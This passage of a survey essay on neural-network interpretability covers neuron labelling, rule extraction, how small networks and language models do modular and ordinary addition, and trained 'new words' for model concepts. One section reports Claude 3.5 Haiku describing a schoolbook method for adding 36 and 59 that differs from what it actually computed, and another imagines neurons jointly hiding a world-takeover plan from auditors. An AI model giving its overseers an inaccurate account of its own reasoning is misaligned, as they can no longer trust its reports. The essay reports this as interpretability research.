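In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published on 10 November as the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron matters mostly when its activation is extreme, in the top or bottom 3% of its range of values. Bushnaq's warning applies here too, since a few per cent of loss can correspond to a lot of computation. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which other neurons drove them and which used them, and called each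 group a mode. Most neurons had one mode, or one that far outweighed the rest.

Their tests of the labels are stricter than a reader's impression. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the test was lenient because the comparison was with random text. Even "something about the western United States" would do fairly well as a description of a neuron about Colorado. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, where 100% is the most that such a replacement could undo. Agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion words and word-pieces, which would be unlikely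 if the description were merely plausible.

Anthropic's research fellows approached names from the output side. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, point out that a neuron can respond to several unrelated inputs and still contribute a single thing. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and also when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description, written from what excites the neuron, doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. (In Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.)

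These results are compatible with superposition and may show where it occurs. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects packed features in the stream but not in the neurons. She argues that packing everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile, and that compression is far more necessary in the stream. The dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B support the last point, since its 459,000 neurons all write into a stream only 4,096 numbers wide. The stream also has no rectifier acting on each of its numbers separately, so it resembles the toy network in the relevant respect. On this view, the mathematics of the three directions is sound but was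 wrongly applied to the neurons.

### Loose criteria and missing pieces

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. "Do it yourself" and "iy" illustrate the difficulty. If an auditor may count every offshoot as part of a neuron's main job, the counting rule is partly responsible for the high share of neurons found to have a single job. This objection applies less to the measurements by Tigges and colleagues, which depend on prediction rather than a judgement of relatedness. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

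Nanda's other objection is that knowing some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee knowing all of it, a problem that better labels would not remove. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately silly example in which a neuron for pointed objects, when it fires together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Both labels would be correct, but an auditor who read the neurons one at a time would not find the plan. Tigges and colleagues describe a milder case of their own, a neuron for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes. Average scores reveal little about such rare uses, which are largely what a safety audit looks for.

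The choice of texts matters for the same reason. A label that holds only on ordinary web text describes only what the neuron does on that text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire's work rests on, since a theory is valuable when it holds for new cases. The post proposes using gibberish, odd strings known to disrupt language models, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and puzzles whose pattern the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

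### Observer or neuron

Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than about the neuron. In one large language model, he found a neuron that fired mostly on the letters "pr", but also on strings of base64 and on some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the strings, translated the Bengali, and found more words with "pr". Similarly, the neuron for "John" looks like a mixture to someone who studies its inputs, but not to someone who studies its output. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post on superposition imagines researchers who have never heard of entropy. They find a neuron whose activation rises with temperature and also when two separate gases mix, and they declare it polysemantic.

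The old test of 4e:55 shows how the error can happen in careful work. Looking for snakes and ferrets was a fair way to test the sleekness hypothesis, and the negative result counted against it, but not against hypotheses that nobody had tried. "No common property" is a claim about every possible description, and a researcher can only rule out the ones they think of.

But a person who is free to search for a unifying word will often find one, even for pictures chosen at random, and "pointed" covers many things. The V shape is a more credible label because it excludes some images. Rounded shapes lower the activation, and the dobermann's face barely activates the neuron. A decisive test would mix the images that most strongly activate two unconnected neurons, hide these mixtures among real cases, and measure how often the labellers found a single theme in the mixtures.

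The claim also cannot hold for every network. Elhage and colleagues generated the features in their networks independently, so the features are unrelated, and a neuron that responds to three of them is a mixture no matter who examines it. The best current evidence suggests that such neurons are uncommon in large language models. Researchers were able to name many of the others by using a better instrument or making a less literal guess.

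Even a correct name describes only part of a neuron's role. The name "V shape" predicts what will excite neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, but it doesn't explain how later layers use the neuron's output to distinguish cars from cats.

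## Why the computation is hard to restate as a procedure

After naming the parts of a network, researchers still have to work out how the parts combine and write that down as a short procedure. In the 1990s they often did this by fitting rules to a network's answers, without looking inside it. More recently, they have tried to read the procedure from the weights and activations, most often using addition as the test case.

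### Rules fitted to a network's answers

Rule extraction replaces a trained network with "if … then" rules that use the designer's own names for the inputs. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed the techniques in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* and warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some form of explanation. *Understanding the data*, a web page on these methods, lists several ways to judge the rules, including accuracy (how often they are right about the world), fidelity (how often they agree with the network) and whether people can understand them.

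These aims pull against each other, as one of the best-known methods shows. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, produces a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests. It works roughly like this:

1. Label every training example with the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.
2. Find the test that best separates the examples with different answers. A test may combine conditions, such as "at least two of these three symptoms".
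3. If too few examples reach a branch, make up new ones that fit the earlier tests, and run the network on them. Each test rests on at least 1,000 examples, real or invented.
4. Extend the tree next at the branch where more tests could gain the most agreement with the network, and stop at 15 tests.

Craven and Shavlik tried this on four tasks. The percentages are for examples kept out of training, and the last column is an average over several runs.

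| Task | Network correct | Tree correct | Tree agrees with network | Tests in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters (where the copying of a gene starts) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The trees predicted more accurately than trees grown directly from the data by a standard method, which needed 155 tests on the protein task. But they explained the networks less well. On promoters, the tree disagreed with the network in one case out of seven, so it classified the DNA correctly more often than it matched the network's output.

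A larger tree could agree more closely, but Craven and Shavlik set the limit to keep the trees readable, and they note that some networks may need very large ones. For example, suppose a hall light has four switches, and flipping any of them changes the light. A tree that tests one switch at a time has to test all four on every path, which takes 15 tests in total, TREPAN's limit. With 20 switches, the tree needs more than a million tests, although a network with about 20 hidden units can compute whether the light is on.

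Even a procedure that agreed perfectly with the network would not necessarily be the one the network uses. TREPAN never uses the weights, and Craven and Shavlik point out that it would work equally well on systems that are not neural networks. Given the four cases of "exclusive or", it would produce the same tree for the sum network and the difference network. Methods that did look at the hidden units had trouble producing short sets of rules. In Craven and Shavlik's earlier work, one family of these methods typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand. Sebastian Thrun had a way to check whether a proposed rule was consistent with a network, but no way to search for a short set of rules.

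### Addition by rotation

In modular addition, counting starts again at 0 after the last number, much as five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add this way using the numbers 0 to 112, then worked out how it did so.

The network turns numbers into angles. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. Adding them gives 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock.

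A network stores an angle as two ordinary numbers, its cosine and its sine. To add two angles in that form, it can use a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

For 9 and 5, the cosine is 0 · (−0.87) − (−1) · 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) · (−0.87) + 0 · 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The wrap-around needs no extra step, because 420 and 60 degrees have the same cosine and sine.

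The network then gives every possible answer c the score cos(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. On a clock, an answer that is off by one hour still scores 0.87. On a ring of 113, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish reliably. The network widens the gap by doing the calculation at several frequencies and adding up the scores. At frequency k, it multiplies every number by k before turning it into an angle. If a clock used frequencies 1 and 5, the correct answer would score 2 and the best wrong answer only 1. The main network in the study used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which nobody had chosen.

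The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers on this ring. It soon memorised those but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it got nearly all of them right too. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues could see the rotation method forming from about pass 1,400, long before the network improved on unfamiliar pairs.

They tested the account by replacing or deleting parts of the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. When they replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while keeping only those five cut it by 70%.

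That last result is unusually good evidence because it means that the parts of the output missing from the explanation were mostly noise, and the network did better without them. Another test also supports the explanation, under which the final step should use only ten directions in activation space, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

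The paper states that this success has limits. The analysis took a lot of manual work and covered only a small network with a single task. The other 79 neurons have no such simple formula. The identities are in any trigonometry textbook, but few programmers would think of using them to add two whole numbers.

### The clock and the pizza

A similar network may add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared transformers that added on a ring of 59 numbers but differed in their attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. Standard attention can multiply activations together, which the trigonometric identities require. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention of some networks at a constant, so those networks could only add the two inputs at that stage.

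The networks with constant attention still learned the task perfectly. Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used a different method, which they named the pizza, in contrast to the clock of Nanda's network. The pizza starts with the same points on a circle but takes the midpoint between them. Here is how both methods handle three pairs that all make 2 on an ordinary clock:

| Sum | Angles | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre |
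|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 60° | 30° | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 270°, 150° | 420° = 60° | 210° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 300°, 120° | 420° = 60° | none | 0 |

The directions 30° and 210° are opposite ends of one line through the centre. Every pair that gives the answer 2 has its midpoint on that line, and every other answer has its own line, so the disc divides into slices. The network needs only absolute values to treat both ends of a line alike, and rectifiers compute these easily, as they do in the difference network for "exclusive or".

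Unlike the clock method, the pizza method breaks down when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, which lies on the line for every answer, so it doesn't indicate which answer is correct. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a ring of 59, but some are nearly so, and the method is unreliable for those pairs. The trained network compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

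This weakness also let Zhong and colleagues tell the methods apart. The correct answer's score should depend on how far apart the two inputs are if the network uses the pizza method, but not if it uses the clock. For the network with constant attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. When the team gradually raised the share of learned attention from none to all, the networks switched rather sharply from pizza to clock, and some near the boundary may have combined the two.

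Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja, Gavin McCracken and colleagues at McGill University reject the division into two algorithms in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They downloaded two of Zhong's networks, one of each kind, and compared the inputs to their hidden neurons. In both networks, these inputs formed the same disc of midpoints. The researchers also proved that the clock cannot arise in that layer under certain conditions, which they found trained networks almost always meet. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

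*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that all these networks run an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. An hour on the clock can be recovered from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, only 2 o'clock leaves a remainder of 2 both times. A ring of 59 numbers can't be split up this way because 59 is prime. According to the paper, each frequency instead orders the ring in its own way and picks out a loose group of candidates that are neighbours in that ordering. The right answer is the number that all the groups share. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the ring's size, and the paper's measurements agree.

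They compare this with searching a network of roads level by level, which is the same method whether the programmer stores the places still to be visited in a linked list or a queue. The comparison is fair, and it makes the number of algorithms depend partly on how much detail counts. One algorithm may be enough to explain why such networks generalise, but finding out which sums a particular network answers with the least confidence requires the detail, because the output scores of Zhong's two networks depended on the inputs in different ways.

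A network with a short procedure can also look as if it has none because of how it is analysed. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) did not attempt a full account of networks trained on multiplication on a ring, but reported that they used all frequencies about equally. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that this result came from the choice of frequencies. The usual ones describe waves along the order 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which suits addition. For multiplication, the numbers should be in order of powers. On a ring of 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, starting from the zeroth. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth, which is 5 (12 is 7 plus 5). In this order only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents, as a slide rule does.

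### How a language model adds 36 and 59

The networks on rings did only arithmetic. A large language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, and it uses the same weights for addition as for everything else it does.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They used a second network with 30 million learned features as a stand-in for the model's neurons, followed how the features influenced one another, and checked the result by changing features in the original model. They found parallel paths. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. Another computes only the last digit, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Together these results give 95, the number nearest to 92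 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it isn't what the model did. The schoolbook method has to finish the ones before it can finish the tens, whereas the traced paths work in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add as training adjusted its weights, and nothing in training required its explanation to match its method.

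Some models do use the schoolbook method, writing out their working before they answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) collected 202 such texts for sums of four- and six-digit numbers, and they include steps that add a carry from an earlier column. This working can affect the answer, unlike an account written afterwards, because the model takes its own earlier words as input.

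The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that isn't a written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence than a label alone, because the output changed exactly as the feature's proposed role implies. But the researchers chose the study's cases from their successes. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of the mechanism.

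### An algorithm or a bag of tricks

Other groups studied openly available models and reached conclusions that sound incompatible. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers below 100. They propose that these models represent a number as a point on a helix, a spiral whose height grows steadily with the number while its angle repeats. The full representation has one value for the height, plus a cosine and a sine for each of four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100). The period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the period of 10 gives the last digit.

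Researchers tested this in GPT-J by running the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's activations with the nine-value description of the right one. This had about 86% of the effect of inserting the model's own activations for the right number. A general statistical summary had 74% of that effect, and a polynomial had 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no effect, so the helix's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

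They then found a helix for the *answer* at the end of the prompt, and concluded that all three models add by the clock method. This step is weaker, because the pizza method also ends with a cosine and a sine of a + b, so the helix shows how the model represents the answer but not which method produced it. The helix also doesn't cover everything the models do with numbers. It did worse than the statistical summary for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation.

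Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". They first found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough to get arithmetic problems right. They then plotted when each neuron was active. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Given 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the model answers 158 because the neurons' combined effect gives that number the highest score.

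By their count, 91% of the most important neurons followed at least one pattern of a recognisable type. A neuron counts if the inputs that excite it overlap enough with the inputs that fit the pattern, so the figure depends on the threshold they chose. They conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor run a robust algorithm. They think periodic features such as those in the helix are real but only part of a more complicated mechanism.

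The three studies disagree less about the parts than their titles suggest. All three found something that tracks the last digit of the result and something that tracks its rough size. A researcher who examines a neuron for "the sum ends in 5" alone would call it a heuristic, but alongside neurons for the other nine last digits, it looks like part of a circle with a period of 10. The studies mainly disagree about whether the parts are organised well enough to be called an algorithm.

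Longer numbers can help test this, because the schoolbook procedure covers sums of any length with the same few steps. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) studied Llama 3.2 1B after extra training on arithmetic. Better internal representations of numbers did not help it much with longer ones, and its accuracy still collapsed when the numbers had more digits than in training. This favours the bag of heuristics, though not conclusively. As the paper points out, a model may fail on a long number because it cannot represent the number, even if its method of adding is sound.

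### What month is six months after August?

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) gives the most detailed account so far, for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the model about months, weekdays and hours, which all repeat in cycles. Since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, the natural guess was that the model moves around that circle, as the small networks rotate on their rings.

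It doesn't. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 in ordinary decimal arithmetic, gets 14, and then converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. (It also gave some probability to 114, perhaps because the model never needs hundreds when it counts months.)

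The method also explained some of the model's mistakes. For example, the model gives the wrong answer when asked for the month twenty months after October, where the correct sum is 30 (10 for October plus 20). For questions that the model answered wrongly, the copied activations contained the correct sum in 63% of the trials. In those trials the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, and a person who saw only the wrong answers would have no reason to suspect the conversion.

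The addition itself depends heavily on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer. Without them, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they were the only active neurons in that layer, accuracy was 86%. The model uses the same neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, and they divide into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, every active neuron contributes an arrow of a certain length and direction, and the sum of these arrows points to the answer's place in that group's cycle. For four hours after 18:00, the answer is 22, so the groups with periods 5 and 10 both point to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5 or 10.

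This partly reconciles the earlier accounts. Each of the 28 neurons responds to a simple pattern, as Nikankin and colleagues would expect, and together they perform an organised calculation on circles, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed. But the finding covers only additions in a single model, and nobody has yet worked out how that model turns 14 into February. The finding also shows that a shape in the activations can be misleading, since the circle of months was there but had no part in the adding. At the position where the answer forms, the circle appears only several layers after the sum.

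Other models may do addition differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained networks on addition from scratch and found that the way they represented numbers depended on how the numbers were split into pieces of text. With nine-digit sums, two different training rules both led to representations with periods of 2, 5 and 10. With three-digit numbers, each kept as a single piece, the representation varied with the training rule and the random starting weights.

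### More than one explanation

Nikankin and colleagues first found the important parts of the model and then asked what those parts compute, while Kantamneni and Tegmark started with a known algorithm and looked for its variables in the activations. With either approach, a researcher who finds something that passes the tests will naturally call it the explanation.

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the tests can narrow the possible explanations of a network to one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence could in principle single out one value for it. The explanations of their small logical networks were not identifiable, whichever direction they searched in.

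An exhaustive search was possible because the networks were tiny. The "exclusive or" network has 18 connections, which allow 262,144 possible sets, and a computer can try them all. The layer of Llama 3.1 8B that contains the 28 adding neurons has about 14,000 neurons, and the number of possible sets has more than 4,000 digits, so nobody can test them all to count the alternatives. The drop to 24% without the 28 neurons makes it unlikely that an entirely separate set in that layer could do the addition, but it does not rule out sets that overlap with the 28 or a different interpretation of the same neurons.

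Some of this variety is harmless. Two accounts that differ only in detail, such as a general method and one way of programming it, can both be true. They compete only if they predict different results for some input or intervention. The clock and pizza accounts do so for pairs of numbers opposite each other on the circle, which is how Zhong and colleagues told their networks apart. Longer numbers might similarly distinguish an algorithm from a bag of heuristics. Méloux and colleagues discuss a stricter standard that requires an explanation to pass several kinds of test. This would eliminate some candidates but might not leave exactly one.

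Even in the best-tested case, therefore, a claim to have found "the explanation" needs to specify its level of detail and the tests used. In 2023 the clock procedure passed every test that Nanda and colleagues devised for their network. By the end of 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues were arguing that networks with the same design compute midpoints in their hidden layer. The 2023 measurements still stand, but researchers no longer agree on which procedure they support.

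## Concepts for which people have no word

Nanda and colleagues could explain how a small network adds because mathematicians already knew about sines and cosines. If the network had used a mathematical idea that nobody had thought of, the same measurements would have shown orderly patterns that they could not explain. Some researchers suspect that large networks contain many regular, useful concepts for which people have no word.

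### The case for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. As an example of a concept that only a machine had, they give move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in the second game of their 2016 match. The move surprised expert players, and according to the paper nobody yet understands the general idea behind it. Hewitt and colleagues expect differences even where human and machine concepts seem to match. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the neuron represents what people mean by sentiment, but what it represents probably differs from that in ways nobody has examined.

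If the premise is right, they argue, interpretability is a communication problem. People need to convey their own concepts to machines to control the machines, and to learn the machines' concepts to understand them. When people need to talk about something new, they coin a word, such as "doomscrolling".

A successful word also has a useful level of abstraction. English has no word for the exact position of the chairs around one particular table, because hardly anyone would use it, while "thing" covers so much that it conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues think a full account of a network's weights is too exact in the same way, and a list of its test scores too general. Words for a network's concepts would fall in between, and people could combine them with the words they already have. (Cammarata's advice to describe neurons without groups of nouns is another attempt to keep familiar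 words from hiding what a neuron does.)

How much this argument proves depends on how strongly one reads its premise. A network may plausibly draw the boundary of "sentiment" somewhere unusual, but it is much harder to show that a network has a concept people lack altogether. The overlap between a network's concepts and people's can be surprisingly large. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations. Hewitt and colleagues expect the remaining gap to widen as models become superhuman, since people by definition don't know how to do what they can't yet do.

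They also answer the objection that existing words are enough. They concede that any concept might be described at length, but a speaker without the word "house" would have to repeat the description every time and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to want new words, but it doesn't establish the "can't" in their title. They also concede that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it. For a learner to understand a concept, it has to lie in what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, which covers what the learner can do with help but not yet alone.

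### Training a new word into a model

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues' method, neologism learning, adds one more:

1. Add an invented word to the vocabulary. Its embedding can start as a copy of the embedding of some unrelated word.
2. Use the invented word in ordinary requests, such as "Give me a recipe for tiramisu. Give me a ___ answer." Pair each request with one response that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't.
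3. Adjust the embedding, by the usual gradient rule, so that the model favours the first response over the second. Leave every other weight alone.

When a request doesn't contain the new word, the model behaves exactly as before.

In their first experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to replace "ensure" in requests like "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Google's Gemma model never met the length limits when the request used "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word.

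Another new word stood for variety. The researchers trained it on successive answers from a stronger model, which could see its earlier answers and had to give a different one each time. They tested the word by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even a hundred tries gave it about a 20% chance. The word made its guesses much more varied, although the training had used general requests, not number games.

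Both words conveyed a human concept to a machine. To go the other way, the team had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word on the best and worst of them, so that the word would mean whatever Gemma rates as good. When asked for an "extremely good" response in this sense, Gemma produced responses that it scored 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. One of the "not good" responses refused to give a tiramisu recipe on the grounds that hazardous ingredients could cause harm. This example shows that Gemma scores refusals low, a preference people can already describe in English.

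In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) also asked the model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven simple concepts in a small version of Gemma, with 2,100 examples each, and had the model describe each word or list synonyms. To check an answer, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

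| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did almost as well as the new words, which supports the view that existing vocabulary is enough, at least for concepts that came from people. The team also trained a word for a less familiar concept, "responses that a stronger model would find more probable". The trained word conveyed this concept to the model, but examples in the prompt generally did not.

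Gemma gave a stranger synonym, "lack", for the word trained on one-sentence answers. The request "Give me a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model that had no part in the training, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The team calls "lack" a machine-only synonym because it affects the models in a way no English speaker would expect, which suggests that a model may use a familiar word for a concept unfamiliar to people.

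### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that only AlphaZero had and teach them to people. They chose chess because people have recorded so much of what they know about it, and because a player's improvement is easy to measure.

AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations of the game. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation AlphaZero preferred and one it rejected, and recorded the network's activations along both. They looked for a direction in the space of activations that scores the preferred continuation higher at every step and uses as few of the network's units as possible. Suppose there are only three units, with activations of (2, 1, 5) for the preferred continuation and (2, 4,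 3) for the rejected one. The directions (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 0) both qualify, since the first scores the continuations 5 and 3, and the second scores them −1 and −4. A second rejected continuation at (2, 0, 3) rules out (0, −1, 0), which scores it 0, above the preferred continuation's −1. The researchers therefore compared each preferred continuation with many rejected ones. They assume that concepts are directions in this space, and acknowledge that they may miss any that are not.

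Most of the directions they found were of no use, so they applied two filters, the first for teachability. As the student, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The student learned as much from 50 passes through a small set of positions as from 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. Its play in unrelated positions also improved more than it did after training on random positions, so some of what it learned was probably not specific to the concept.

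The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' spanned 7,857. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from the human ones, which removed another 27.1%. Of every thousand candidates, about 17 passed both filters. The test measures novelty only indirectly, because an idea may be poorly represented in human games even though grandmasters know it, if they rarely get the chance to use it.

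Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on 36 to 48 puzzles each. They solved a first set alone, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
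|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses in whole puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if it was calculated across concepts. The improvement is probably real, but less certain than the paper suggests.

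It is also unclear what caused the grandmasters' improvement. The study compared the student network with one trained on random positions, but it had no comparison group for the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odd-looking moves, though they think this is less likely for top players than for others because top players already search for such moves.

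One puzzle shows the difficulty the players faced. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and, several moves later, a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king.

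The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. They summarise the concept roughly as White using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term gains, which would also fit many games that AlphaZero did not play. The players called the ideas "clever", "something new" and "not natural", and could explain particular moves well. But they learned to apply something that neither they nor the researchers could define, much as people learn to recognise a painter's style.

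### Science has few chess puzzles

That may satisfy a chess player, but a scientist also has to explain a method to colleagues. The reporter Grace Huckins discusses this difficulty in *The Prediction Revolution*, a book excerpted in MIT Technology Review on 30 November 2026. Been Kim, who worked on both the chess study and the papers on new words, concedes that science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, according to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026). A chess puzzle has a best move that a stronger player can supply, and the learner can find it without giving reasons, but research problems often lack both properties.

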